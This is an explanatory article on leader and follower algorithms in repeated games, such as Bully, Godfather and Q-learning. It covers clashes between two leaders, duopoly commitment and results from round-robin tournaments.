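# When two leader algorithms meet in repeated games, and when leading beats following

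## What do leading and following mean in a repeated game?

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice for many rounds, and each sees what the other did. Algorithms for these games tend to either follow or lead. A follower plays whatever gives it the highest payoff against the opponent's behaviour and ignores its own influence on that behaviour. A leader sticks to an action or a threat and relies on the opponent to adapt. Leading often earns a high payoff against a follower, but two leaders with incompatible aims can keep each other in the worst outcome of the game.

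Bidders in US radio spectrum auctions have a reason to lead without saying so. The government sells many licences at once, and bidders break the law if they discuss how to divide them. Stone and Littman's *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games* gives an example of a threat made through bids alone. Bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million and competing with bidder B for licence 63. B now bids $1.1 million on licence 37 and $13,000,037 on licence 63. By ending the second bid in 37, B links the two bids and threatens to make licence 37 more expensive if A keeps competing for licence 63.

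### Five games

The simplest setting for leading and following is a matrix game. Two players choose actions at the same time, and a table gives both payoffs for every pair of actions. In the repeated version, they play the same game over and over, and each tries to get the highest average payoff. In *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (2001), Littman and Stone set leaders against followers in four games with two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". The games differ only in the payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects.

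| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 each | cooperator 1.5, defector 3.5 | 1 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 each | cooperator 0, defector 5 | 1 each |
| Assurance | 3 each | cooperator 0, defector 2 | 1 each |
| Deadlock | 3 each | cooperator 2, defector 0 | 1 each |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other. Cooperating means yielding, defecting means insisting, and both players do worst if both insist. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would gain from mutual cooperation. In assurance, each player does better by matching the other. In deadlock, cooperating is always better, so the players have no conflict. In a fifth game, battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different films. If they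 choose the same film, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1; if they choose differently, both get 0.

A small auction can produce one of these tables, in this case a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two bidders value each of two items at $4, and the bidding runs from $1 to $3. An uncontested item sells for $1, so its buyer gains $3. If both bid on the same item, the price rises to $3 and the winner is chosen at random, so each gains 50 cents on average. If each bids on a different item, each gains $3. If one bids on both items and the other on only one, the first gains $3.50 on average and the second 50 cents. If both bid on both items, each gains $1 on average.

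A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In chicken, the best response to insisting is to yield, which earns 1.5 rather than 1, and the best response to yielding is to insist, which earns 3.5 rather than 3. Two choices that are best responses to each other form a Nash equilibrium. Chicken has two equilibria in which one player insists and the other yields, and a third in which each player insists at random half the time and earns 2.25 on average. The only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. In assurance, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. A leader can make the most difference in games like this, where the definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

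A player's security level is the average payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. It is 1.5 in chicken (always yield), 1 in the prisoner's dilemma and in assurance (always defect) and 2 in deadlock (always cooperate). In battle of the sexes a player has to randomise, and choosing its favourite film with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 2/3. Playing safe can be a poor plan, since two players who both do so in the prisoner's dilemma forgo 2 points a round. But the security level also limits any threat, because no opponent can push a careful player's average below it.

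### What commitment is worth

In 1934, Heinrich von Stackelberg showed that in a market with two firms, a firm that can fix its output before its rival chooses does better than one that has to choose at the same time. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the general form, in which the leader works out the follower's best response to each of the leader's strategies, then commits to the strategy that earns it the most given that response. If the leader can commit to a random mixture of actions and the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, the leader earns at least as much as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. This guarantee fails if the leader must commit to a single action. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, a player who commits to heads loses because the other can respond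 with whichever side wins.

In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham use a game in which the profitable commitment looks like a mistake. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down earns the row player one point more than Up, whatever the column player does. So if both choose at once, the row player picks Down, the column player answers with Left, and the row player gets 2. If the row player instead picks Up every round, a column player that learns will eventually switch to Right, and the row player gets 3. The row player can do better still by picking Up with probability one third in each round. Left and Right are then equally good for the column player, and if it settles on Right, the row player averages about 3.67.

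Leadership requires a follower that can see the commitment, as Garrido-Merchán points out. In a single round, the row player could only announce Up, and the column player would have good reason to doubt the announcement. Repetition gives the column player a record of past play, which is evidence of the commitment but not proof, since the leader can change course in a later round.

Repetition also gives a leader more to commit to. In *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024) let the leader commit to a whole algorithm whose moves may depend on what the follower has done. In a single prisoner's dilemma, commitment doesn't help the leader because the follower defects whatever the leader does. Over many rounds, the leader can prescribe a sequence of moves and threaten to defect forever if the follower deviates. The follower then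 needs to average only slightly more than its security level of 1 per round to comply. With the payoffs in the table, a leader in a long game could approach 4.33 per round by defecting against a cooperating follower two thirds of the time and cooperating with it one third. Collina and colleagues put the follower's worst rounds first and its rewards last, so that it never gains by deviating early.

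### Two followers

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, counts the opponent's past actions, treats their frequencies as the probabilities of the next action and plays a best response. In chicken, this means insisting as long as the opponent has yielded in more than half the recorded rounds, and yielding otherwise. Suppose a player starts with an imaginary record of five yields and one insistence, and faces an opponent that always insists. After four rounds in which both insist, the count is five all, and the player yields from the fifth round on. An opponent that knows the rule can therefore accept a payoff of 1 in each of the first four rounds to get 3.5 in every later round. The method's weakness is its assumption that the opponent draws its actions from fixed probabilities, which is false whenever the opponent is following a plan or is itself learning.

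Q-learning works without a model of the opponent and without knowing the payoff table. For every state x and action i it keeps an estimate Q(x, i) of the total payoff from taking that action and acting as well as possible from then on. After each round it shifts the estimate towards what has just happened:

Q(x, i) ← (1 − α) · Q(x, i) + α · [r + γ · max Q(y, i′)]

Here r is the payoff just received, y is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions i′ available there. The learning rate α sets how far one round can move the estimate, and the discount rate γ sets how much weight later payoffs get. Littman and Stone used 0.1 for α and 0.9 for γ. Their learners took the action with the highest estimate nine times in ten and otherwise acted at random, to find out whether a neglected action had become better.

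Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, Q-learning finds a best response, within the limits of what the learner can remember. The two researchers tested a memoryless learner, which has a single state, and a remembering learner, whose state is its own previous action. Memory determines whether punishment can work. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, so its punishment arrives one round after a defection. The memoryless learner attributes the loss to whatever action it is taking by then, while the remembering learner can connect it with the earlier defection. Even so, steady cooperation is worth only slightly more than defecting once and then returning to cooperation. With γ at 0.9, the first is worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30 and the second 5 + 0.9 · 0 + 0.81 · 30 = 29.3.

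### Two leaders

Bully always plays the action that pays it most if the opponent best-responds. Write M₁(i, j) for the leader's payoff and M₂(i, j) for the follower's when the leader plays i and the follower plays j. Bully then plays

i* = argmax over i of M₁(i, j*(i)), where j*(i) = argmax over j of M₂(i, j).

In chicken, if Bully yields, the follower's best response is to insist, and Bully gets 1.5. If Bully insists, the follower's best response is to yield, and Bully gets 3.5. So Bully insists in every round, whatever the opponent does. The name "Bully" fits this behavior better than it fits the algorithm's behavior in other games. In assurance and deadlock, the same formula selects cooperation. In the game from Powers and Shoham, it selects Up, and if the follower responds with Right, both players do better than at the Nash equilibrium.

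Godfather combines an offer with a threat. It chooses a target pair of actions that gives each player more than its security level, and plays its own half in the first round. It plays that half again whenever the opponent played the other half in the previous round. Otherwise it plays whatever limits the opponent to the opponent's security level. In the prisoner's dilemma this rule is tit-for-tat. In chicken the target is mutual yielding and the punishment is to insist, which limits the opponent to at most 1.5. Punishing can also hurt Godfather in chicken, because both players get 1 if the opponent keeps insisting.

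Littman and Stone note that for a threat to work, the leader must communicate what it will do, and the opponent must believe it and be able to see that provoking the leader would leave it worse off. Sometimes the opponent does better by provoking the leader. Stone and Littman illustrate Godfather with the following game, in which Godfather picks the row.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
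| Top | 1, 4 | 2, 1 | 6, 3 |
| Bottom | 5, 1 | 2, 5 | 9, 2 |

The security levels are 2 for Godfather and about 2.7 for the opponent, and only Top with Right gives both players more. So Godfather plays Top and expects Right. But the opponent can get 4 by playing Left against Top, then return to Right during the single round of punishment. The mixture of rows that punishes hardest still gives an opponent playing Right about 2.6. The opponent then averages 3.3 over the two rounds, more than the 3 it gets from Top with Right. Powers and Shoham prevent this in their own version of Godfather, which makes only offers that the opponent can't gain overall by departing from for one round.

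Both leaders have to know the opponent's payoffs, whereas fictitious play needs only its own and Q-learning needs neither player's. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) studies leading against another kind of opponent, the "no-regret" learner, which does at least as well in the long run as any single fixed action would have done against the same moves. It examines how a player can learn, through repeated play, to steer such learners to the Stackelberg outcome.

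### Leaders against followers

In their 2001 experiment, Littman and Stone ran every pairing of algorithms 100 times, for 30,000 rounds each time. The figures are average payoffs per round to the algorithm named first, taken over the last 5,000 rounds.

| Pairing | Deadlock | Assurance | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless learner against its copy | 2.804 | 1.431 | 1.179 | 2.452 |
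| Remembering learner against its copy | 2.803 | 1.662 | 1.204 | 2.868 |
| Bully against memoryless learner | 2.950 | 2.850 | 1.202 | 3.375 |
| Bully against remembering learner | 2.950 | 2.850 | 1.198 | 3.374 |
| Godfather against memoryless learner | 2.808 | 1.387 | 1.383 | 2.849 |
| Godfather against remembering learner | 2.805 | 2.805 | 2.947 | 2.948 |

Bully's payoff of 3.375 in chicken is what it would earn against a learner that yields whenever it isn't acting at random. A learner that acts at random in a tenth of the rounds picks the wrong one of two actions in a twentieth of them, which gives Bully 0.95 · 3.5 + 0.05 · 1 = 3.375. The same calculation gives the learner about 1.48, compared with the 2.452 it could expect against its own copy, so the leader's gain here comes largely at the follower's expense.

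In the assurance game, two learners often settle on mutual defection, but Bully always cooperates, which leads either type of learner to the better equilibrium. The learner's occasional random defections lower Bully's payoff more than the learner's own, so the follower ends up slightly ahead of the leader. Godfather gets much the same result with the learner that has memory but fails with the memoryless one, which cannot link the punishment to the move that caused it.

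The two leaders differ most in the prisoner's dilemma. Bully can only defect, so it earns more than 1 only when the learner randomly cooperates. Godfather and the remembering learner are the only pair to reach cooperation, with a payoff of 2.947. Against the memoryless learner, Godfather averaged 1.383 with wide variation between runs, so it sometimes got that learner to cooperate for a while. In deadlock, the leaders had no better outcome to steer the learner toward, and Bully had a small advantage because it never moves randomly.

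Followers playing each other did better in chicken than one might expect. Two memoryless learners drifted into one of the two lopsided equilibria, and chance decided which of them insisted, so their payoffs averaged near 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.703. Two remembering learners earned 2.868 each with almost no variation. Their joint payoff of 5.74 is well above the 4.85 that Bully and its follower earn together. From a preliminary look at these matches, the researchers reported that the learners yield to each other for a while, then one tries insisting and profits until the other readjusts, and the cycle repeats every few dozen rounds. Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, later used calculation instead of observation to find which strategies are best responses to each other for Q-learners that remember one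 round. This identified every possible pure equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt (a relative of assurance) and hawk-dove (a relative of chicken).

The 2001 results cover small symmetric games and one setting of the learning parameters. They include no match between two leaders, though the authors remark that Bully against Bully would end in mutual defection.

### An opponent that nobody can lead

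Leading works through the opponent's preferences, and an opponent may have none. Knobbout and Vreeswijk (2011) give an example in *Sequential targeted optimality as a new criterion for teaching and following*. The row player gets 1 if the players choose Top and Left or Bottom and Right, and 0 otherwise. The column player always gets 0. Bully has no best response to exploit, because every response is equally good for the column player, and Godfather can neither reward nor punish. The row player can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 0.5 by choosing Top and Bottom with equal probability. Beyond that, it is sensible for the row player to follow, by watching whether the column player favours one side and playing a best response.

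When one player's gain is always the other's loss, committing to a mixed strategy earns a player exactly their security level, which they could guarantee without committing.

Knobbout and Vreeswijk also doubt that the two roles are clearly separate. Godfather reacts to its opponent's moves, which sounds like following, and a Q-learner with a low learning rate changes course so slowly that it partly leads. In practice, the important difference is which algorithm gives way to the other, and that depends on the pairing.

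For this reason researchers compare algorithms in round-robin tournaments. Each algorithm plays every other, and usually a copy of itself, and its score is its average over all its matches. Powers and Shoham tested their algorithm this way against a field that included Bully, Godfather and Q-learning. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, but only the last 20,000 counted, so algorithms weren't penalized for earlier losses while they were learning or waiting for the opponent to give in. The choice of entrants matters just as much. Against the two Q-learners in chicken, Bully averages 3.37, Godfather 2.90, the remembering learner 2.70 and the memoryless learner 2.42. Those opponents are both followers, and the ranking could change if other leaders entered.

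## What happens when two leaders meet?

A leader's target consists of the action it plays and the action it expects from its opponent. Two leaders clash when either plays an action the other did not expect. If the row player aims at the pair (i, j) and the column player aims at (k, l), they actually play (i, l). They avoid a clash only if i = k and j = l, that is, if their targets are the same.

### Bully against Bully

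Bully never changes its action, so its match against a copy needs no simulation. The table below shows the two options Bully compares in each of the four games from Littman and Stone, and what two Bullies then earn per round.

| Game | If Bully cooperates | If Bully defects | Bully's choice | Two Bullies earn | Security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | follower cooperates, Bully gets 3 | follower cooperates, Bully gets 0 | cooperate | 3 each | 2 |
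| Assurance | follower cooperates, Bully gets 3 | follower defects, Bully gets 1 | cooperate | 3 each | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | follower defects, Bully gets 0 | follower defects, Bully gets 1 | defect | 1 each | 1 |
| Chicken | follower defects, Bully gets 1.5 | follower cooperates, Bully gets 3.5 | defect | 1 each | 1.5 |

In deadlock and assurance, each Bully cooperates and expects the other to cooperate, so both get the highest payoff in the game. In assurance, this payoff is about twice what two learners earn.

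Two Bullies don't clash in the prisoner's dilemma either, but they score poorly. Each defects, predicts that the other will defect, and gets the 1 point it predicted. Two learners score only slightly more, at 1.18 or 1.20. Most of the difference comes from exploration, since two players who always defected except for a random move in a tenth of the rounds would average 1.15.

When two Bullies play chicken, neither yields, because each is designed for an opponent that yields. Both get 1 in every round, although either could guarantee itself 1.5 by yielding. Two learners average 2.45 or 2.87 in the same game. Bully earned the most against the learners in chicken, but it gets the game's worst outcome against its own copy, which lowers its score in most round-robin tournaments.

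Two Bullies also clash in battle of the sexes. A follower would go to whichever film Bully chose, so Bully would get 2 by choosing its favourite and 1 by choosing the other. Each Bully therefore goes to its own favourite, and both get 0, which is below their security level of 2/3.

Two leaders can clash even when their positions in the game differ. In the game from Powers and Shoham, the row player's Bully picks Up and counts on Right, for a payoff of 3. The column player's Bully expects to earn 1 from Left, which the row player should answer with Down, and 0 from Right, so it picks Left. The result is Up and Left, which gives the row player 1 and the column player 0. Both would get one point more at the ordinary equilibrium of Down and Left. The column player is already playing its half of that equilibrium, so from its point of view the row player's choice of Up causes the clash.

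Littman and Stone attribute poor results between leaders to the fact that Bully and Godfather are both built on the assumption that the opponent can adapt. They note that the most successful pairings are between a leader and a follower. Knobbout and Vreeswijk describe the same problem among agents that try to "teach" each other different outcomes, and add that nobody outside the game assigns the roles of leader and follower.

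### Godfather against Godfather

Littman and Stone suggest that Godfather may be the safer leader in chicken, because two Godfathers would cooperate. Both yield in the first round. Since each has then played its half of the target, both yield again, and each earns 3 per round for the rest of the match without carrying out the threat.

The same happens in the other three games, but two Godfathers cannot disagree in any of the four, because a target must give both players more than their security levels and only mutual cooperation does. In chicken, for example, a player who yields to an insisting opponent gets 1.5, which only equals the security level.

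In battle of the sexes, both films qualify as targets, because even the player who goes along with the other's choice gets 1, which is more than 2/3. Godfather's definition doesn't determine which one to pick. If both Godfathers pick the same film, they meet there every time, and one gets 2 and the other 1. Suppose instead that players A and B each pick their own favourite, film A and film B respectively.

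In round 1, A goes to film A, B goes to film B, and both get 0. Each has seen the other depart from the target, so both punish in round 2. To hold B to its security level, A chooses film A with probability 2/3 and film B with probability 1/3, so B expects 2/3 from either film. B does the same with the films reversed. They choose the same film with probability 4/9, and each has an expected payoff of 2/3.

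The problem gets worse in round 3. Suppose the random draw sent B to film A in round 2. A has been demanding that move, so it returns to its own half of the target and chooses film A with certainty. But B went there only as part of its punishment. If A was also at film A in round 2, B keeps punishing and chooses film A again only one time in three, so the two usually fail to meet again in round 3.

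The long-run average follows from one equation. Let x be the probability that a player chooses its own favourite. It does so with certainty if the opponent gave way in the previous round, which has probability 1 − x, and otherwise with probability 2/3:

x = (1 − x) · 1 + x · 2/3, so x = 3/4.

The players therefore meet at film A in 3/16 of the rounds and at film B in another 3/16, and miss each other in the remaining 5/8. Each player's average payoff is (2 + 1) · 3/16 = 9/16, or about 0.56.

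Each player gets less than it could guarantee itself. While A is punishing, B averages 2/3 whatever it does. But in a quarter of the rounds, A chooses film A with certainty. B goes to film A only a quarter of the time, so it averages 1/4 in those rounds.

Two Godfathers with different targets still do better than two Bullies, who get 0, because their random punishments sometimes lead them to choose the same film. They lose because each responds in every round to the other's punishment as if it were a fresh offence, whereas Bullies lose because neither reacts to anything. If Godfather could not randomise, its harshest punishment would be to stay at its own film, and it would behave exactly like Bully.

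Bully and Godfather can also clash. In chicken, Godfather yields in the first round and Bully gets 3.5. Godfather then insists in every later round, and both get 1. In battle of the sexes, if Godfather targets the other film, Bully stays at its favourite while Godfather punishes. From the second round on, Bully averages 2/3 and Godfather 1/3. Godfather's threat holds Bully to no more than its security level, as designed, but Bully has no way of responding to it.

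Compromise targets give the players less to disagree about. Stone and Littman extended Godfather's idea to a pair of outcomes that the players visit in a fixed sequence, which in symmetric games means taking turns. In battle of the sexes, taking turns would give each player an average of 1.5 per round. The two leaders would still have to agree on which film comes first. If each started with its own favourite and kept to its own schedule, they would never choose the same film.

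### Two firms that both try to lead

Economists have studied clashes between leaders in two-firm markets since the 1920s. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If a firm expects its rival to produce q, its best response is to produce (12 − q)/2.

- If both firms follow, each settles on 4 units. The price is 4, and each earns 16.
- If one leads, it produces 6 and the follower responds with 3. The price is 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9.
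- If both lead, each produces 6 and counts on the other to produce 3. The price falls to 0, and so do both profits.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1996), in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership*, study what happens when both firms can commit. Each firm either fixes its output in the first period or waits until the second, when it can see whether its rival has committed. The table shows the firms' profits, with the row firm's first, when a firm can commit only to the leader's output.

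| | Rival commits | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| Wait | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

The payoffs have the same order as in chicken, so each player does best to commit if the rival waits and to wait if the rival commits. Littman and Stone similarly describe two smart algorithms in chicken, each holding off learning for as long as possible, as playing "a kind of meta-game of chicken".

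Arthur Bowley in 1924 and Stackelberg in 1934 gave the first accounts of the case. According to Wako and Ohta, in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, Stackelberg named it the Bowley duopoly. He thought one firm might give in for a time but would eventually try to regain the lead, because the follower earns less, and the struggle would start again. He concluded that theory could not in general determine which firm would win. His book, translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011), ends with a chapter on economic policy that includes sections on unstable markets, safeguarding equilibrium as a task of policy, and fascist corporative markets.

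Economists also disagreed about what two leaders would do. Julien, Musy and Saïdi (2014), in *Exploring Duopoly Markets with Conjectural Variations*, distinguish two versions. In the usual textbook version, each firm produces the leader's quantity and wrongly expects the other to follow, which gives the zero profits above. In their own version, each firm believes that for every unit it adds, its rival would cut output by half a unit, but each is right about how much the other is producing. With the numbers used here, each firm then produces 4.8 units and earns 11.52, which is less than two followers earn but well above zero. Bully fits the textbook version because it chooses its action in advance and never compares its expectation with what the opponent does.

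From 1924 to 1949, economists debated whether firms' beliefs about each other had to be consistent. *The escape from conjectural variations* (Giocoli, 2005) recounts that most neoclassical economists of the time refused to require consistency, partly because it demanded too much forecasting ability from firms.

The damage from a clash may also be unequal. If one firm has a production cost of 1 per unit and the other has none, their leader outputs are 5 and 6.5. If both commit to these outputs, the price is 0.50, and the high-cost firm loses 2.50 while the low-cost firm still earns 3.25. The high-cost firm also has less to gain from leading, 1.39 over simultaneous choice compared with 2.35 for its rival. Van Damme and Hurkens conclude that if each firm weighs these risks, the low-cost firm will lead and the other will wait. Their argument requires that the firms' costs differ and that both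 firms know this, so it doesn't apply to two identical leaders. Puu (2018), in *Stackelberg*, suggests that the firm with the better financial backing would presumably win such economic warfare.

A third party may profit when both players lead, and may pay them to keep doing so. Wako and Ohta consider two retailers who buy from the same producer. Suppose customers would pay at most 12 and production costs nothing. By their formulas, when one retailer leads and the other follows, the producer earns 27, the leader 4.50 and the follower 2.25. If both retailers lead, they sell more but earn nothing, while the producer earns 36. The producer can then pay each retailer 4.50, as much as a leader earns against a follower, and keep 27. If one retailer followed and the producer raised that retailer's profit to 4.50, the producer would keep only 24.75. Wako and Ohta connect this with price wars in Japanese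 retailing, where the brewer Asahi paid retailers rebates of 7 to 9 per cent of gross sales. The rebates fit the model, but a producer could have other reasons for paying them.

### Why neither leader corrects the mistake

When two leaders clash, every round gives each of them evidence that the other isn't following. Bully can't use this evidence because it chooses its action from the payoffs alone. Godfather uses only the previous round, so it can decide whether to punish but can't detect that a thousand earlier punishments have failed.

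Letting a leader switch to its best response whenever that earns more would not solve the problem, because leading depends on giving up such short-term gains. In the duopoly, a leader that produces 6 while its follower produces 3 could earn 20.25 instead of 18 in the next round by cutting output to 4.5. The follower would then start to expand, and the leader would lose its advantage. Puu notes that even a successful leader could always make this short-term gain. But a leader that ignores all such gains will also ignore the 9 it could earn by following when its rival refuses to give way. Puu's own model lets each firm switch to leading whenever the resulting profit exceeds a set share, such as 50 or 75 per cent, of what it expects from its best response. In some outcomes, both firms still choose to lead.

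A rival leader is also hard to tell from a slow follower. The player using fictitious play in the earlier example insisted for four rounds before it yielded. If its imaginary record had held 500 yields instead of five, it would have insisted for 499 rounds. Its moves in those rounds would be identical to Bully's, and an opponent that gave up after 400 rounds would have given up too early.

Littman and Stone point out that an agent could benefit from convincing a leader that the agent can't recognise the effects of its own actions well enough to be worth threatening. A leader that meets an unresponsive opponent may therefore be facing another leader, a slow learner or a follower pretending to be unresponsive.

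### What random moves change

Occasional random moves do little to break the deadlock between two Bullies. If each makes a random move in a tenth of the rounds, the average payoff in chicken rises from 1 to about 1.15, because the Bullies sometimes yield by accident. But neither keeps a record of the result, so each is as likely to yield in the next round as before. A Q-learner would record that yielding had given a higher payoff and use that in later rounds.

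Random errors hurt two Godfathers with the same target. Suppose A and B are both cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and A defects by mistake. In the next round B punishes A, while A, having seen B cooperate, goes back to cooperating. A then punishes B for that defection, so the players take turns defecting and average 2.5 instead of 3. A second error may restore cooperation or set off mutual defection, which lasts until a third error.

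If errors are independent and equally likely for both players, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of the four outcomes, however rare the errors are. This gives an average payoff of 2.25 in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In deadlock, where the players have no conflict, it gives only 1.5, less than the 2 each could guarantee by always cooperating. Noise can therefore make two leaders spend much of the match punishing each other even when their interests align.

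Two Godfathers that share a target recover from mistakes more easily in battle of the sexes, because the punishment in that game is random. If both want film A and player B goes to film B by mistake, player B returns to film A in the next round. Player A, while punishing the mistake, also goes to film A two times out of three, and in that case the error has no further effect.

### Two learners in place of two leaders

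Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested simplified versions of two "universal" learners, algorithms meant to cope with almost any environment. AIξ assigns probabilities to ways the opponent might respond to the last round, updates them as it plays, and looks about eight rounds ahead. FoE ("Follow or Explore") chooses among 16 fixed rules for responding to the last round. It mostly uses rules that have done well but sometimes tries others.

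In their version of chicken, each player gets 0 if both insist and 2 if both yield. If only one insists, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Taking turns insisting would give each player 2.5 on average, but two identical copies of AIξ couldn't do this because they made the same move as each other in every round.

Symmetry between the players causes this apparent clash, and a small difference between them removes it. When Poland and Hutter let one copy look nine rounds ahead instead of eight, that copy ended up insisting while the other yielded. Such a difference would not help two Bullies, who clash even in the lopsided game from Powers and Shoham. It doesn't always help learners either. In the prisoner's dilemma, copies with unequal foresight didn't learn to cooperate at all.

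In battle of the sexes, two copies of AIξ had no such difficulty and learned to alternate between the films. One likely reason is that the two players have different payoff tables in this game, so identical algorithms need not make identical choices. Against FoE, AIξ always got its preferred film, and in chicken it was usually the one that insisted. FoE plays almost at random at first, and by the time it has learned anything, AIξ is already insisting. In a minority of the chicken matches, FoE happened to insist often enough early on that AIξ yielded.

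Poland and Hutter also included an opponent closer to a leader, a "stubborn" player that yields only after its opponent has insisted three times in a row. AIξ explored too little to discover that a third insistence would work, so it gave in. FoE explored more, discovered this and took the better role. When two insistences were enough, AIξ also discovered that insisting worked. Unlike Bully, the stubborn player could be made to yield, so its payoff depended on whether its opponent insisted long enough to discover this.

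## How have committed leaders fared in tournaments?

Leaders that never adapt have placed anywhere from joint first to third from last in several large round-robin tournaments. They did best when most opponents were learners and a learner could gain by giving way. They did badly against copies of themselves, but each met only one copy among many opponents, so these matches had little effect on the final scores.

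### Against learners

In *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, Powers and Shoham describe a 2004 tournament of eleven algorithms. The games came from GAMUT, a program that generates examples of many well-known kinds of game. Six entrants were learners. Four never adapted: Bully, a variant called BullyMixed, a random player, and a maximin player, which plays whatever guarantees its security level. The eleventh was their own MetaStrategy, which can lead or follow. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted.

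BullyMixed can commit to a random mixture of actions, and if several commitments give it the same payoff, it picks the one that is best for the opponent. It did well against the learners. Against the four players that never adapt, the learners all did about equally well and the fixed players earned little. A leader can't influence an opponent that never adapts, so it gets only what its chosen action earns against that opponent.

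MetaStrategy had the highest average payoff against every opponent except itself. BullyMixed earned more against MetaStrategy than MetaStrategy earned against a copy of itself, because MetaStrategy always yields to BullyMixed. In Powers and Shoham's version of chicken, this gives BullyMixed 4 and MetaStrategy 1.

*Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2008) compared eleven algorithms on 600 GAMUT games of 13 kinds, with two to ten actions per player. The researchers had no new algorithm to promote, which they thought was true of few earlier comparisons. Every algorithm played every other and itself, in both positions, which made 11 × 11 × 600 = 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted. The researchers rescaled all payoffs to between 0 and 1.

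The leader "determined" finds the game's Nash equilibria, selects the one that gives it the highest payoff, and plays its own part of that equilibrium forever. Unlike Bully, it can't commit to an action that isn't a best response to the reply it expects. In the game with Up and Down from the first section, Bully picks Up, but determined picks Down because Down with Left is the only equilibrium. In chicken, Bully and determined both refuse to yield.

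Two followers had the highest averages. Q-learning averaged 0.714, and RV, which gradually shifts towards actions with higher payoffs, averaged 0.710. The random player averaged 0.480. The difference between the top two was not statistically significant, but both did significantly better than every other algorithm, including determined.

Determined looks better when the results are split by opponent. For each opponent, the researchers listed the algorithm with the highest average and any others they couldn't statistically distinguish from it. Determined was on the list for six of the eleven opponents: Q-learning, RV and two similar learners, the random player, and the researchers' version of MetaStrategy. Against RV, it was the only algorithm on the list.

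Fictitious play is also a follower, but determined was not among the best choices against it. Both algorithms tended to get lower payoffs against each other than against other opponents. Ties may be part of the reason. If several replies to determined's action give fictitious play the same payoff, nothing in its rule favors the reply that is best for determined.

### Against copies

In the 2004 tournament, both versions of Bully finished near last in self-play, while MetaStrategy came a close second to one of the learners. BullyMixed can commit to a mixture, but this doesn't help it in chicken. In Powers and Shoham's version of the game, both players get 2 if both yield and 0 if both insist. A follower yields only if BullyMixed insists at least two thirds of the time, and above that threshold BullyMixed earns more by insisting more often. It therefore insists in every round, so two copies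 both get 0, as two Bullies do.

Determined also did worse against its copy than against other opponents. Its worst, typical and best matches were all worse in self-play. Fictitious play and the version of MetaStrategy had the same problem, so it isn't unique to leaders. Q-learning was the exception, doing better against its copy than against others and earning the highest self-play average of all.

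Even so, when determined was the opponent, no other algorithm did better than determined itself across the whole range of results. Zawadzki and colleagues attribute this to their choice of games. Only one equilibrium existed in 58.5 per cent of the games, so two copies of determined had to aim at the same outcome. They could clash in at most 249 of the 600 games, and in some of those the same equilibrium was best for both.

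The researchers also treated the choice of algorithm as a game, with the average results as payoffs. Determined was a best response to itself in seven of the 13 kinds of game, but over all the games together, the best responses to it were five algorithms that adapt. To check how far the overall result depended on chance, the researchers repeatedly drew random samples of their matches. The only stable pair was Q-learning against itself in 90.2 per cent of the samples, and determined against Q-learning in the other 9.8 per cent.

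How often two leaders clash depends on how they choose their targets, and the smallest games show this most clearly. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) uses 144 games with two actions per player, which cover every way two players can rank the four outcomes without ties. Applying the two leaders' rules to these games gives the following counts.

| Equilibria in single actions | Games | Two Bullies clash in | Two determined players clash in |
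|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| One | 108 | 12 | 0 |
| Two | 18 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 144 | 39 | 9 |

Two Bullies clash in nine games, including chicken and battle of the sexes, because each player prefers a different equilibrium, and two determined players clash in these games for the same reason. Two Bullies also clash in the 12 games with one equilibrium, where one of them tries to lead the other away from it. In the 18 games without an equilibrium in single actions, at least one player always wants to switch actions, so two Bullies can't both predict each other correctly. Two determined players don't clash in these 30 games because each game has only one equilibrium to choose, which may be a random mixture. How determined does against itself is therefore a poor guide to how Bully does against itself.

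### Shared and opposed interests

Bouzy and Métivier (2010), in *Multi-agent Learning Experiments on Repeated Matrix Games*, compared twelve algorithms in games with random payoffs between −9 and 9. Most experiments gave each player three actions. Eight of the algorithms were learners, and the other four, including Bully, never adapted. All rounds counted toward the score. The researchers removed the weakest algorithm at intervals until one remained, and ran separate tournaments for three classes of game. They give no self-play result for Bully.

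| Class of game | Bully's place | Bully's average per round | Games before Bully's removal | Games in the tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 7th | 4.03 | 145 | 231 |
| Identical payoffs | 3rd | 7.39 | 5,847 | 5,848 |
| Opposed payoffs | 10th | −1.44 | 3 | 1,723 |

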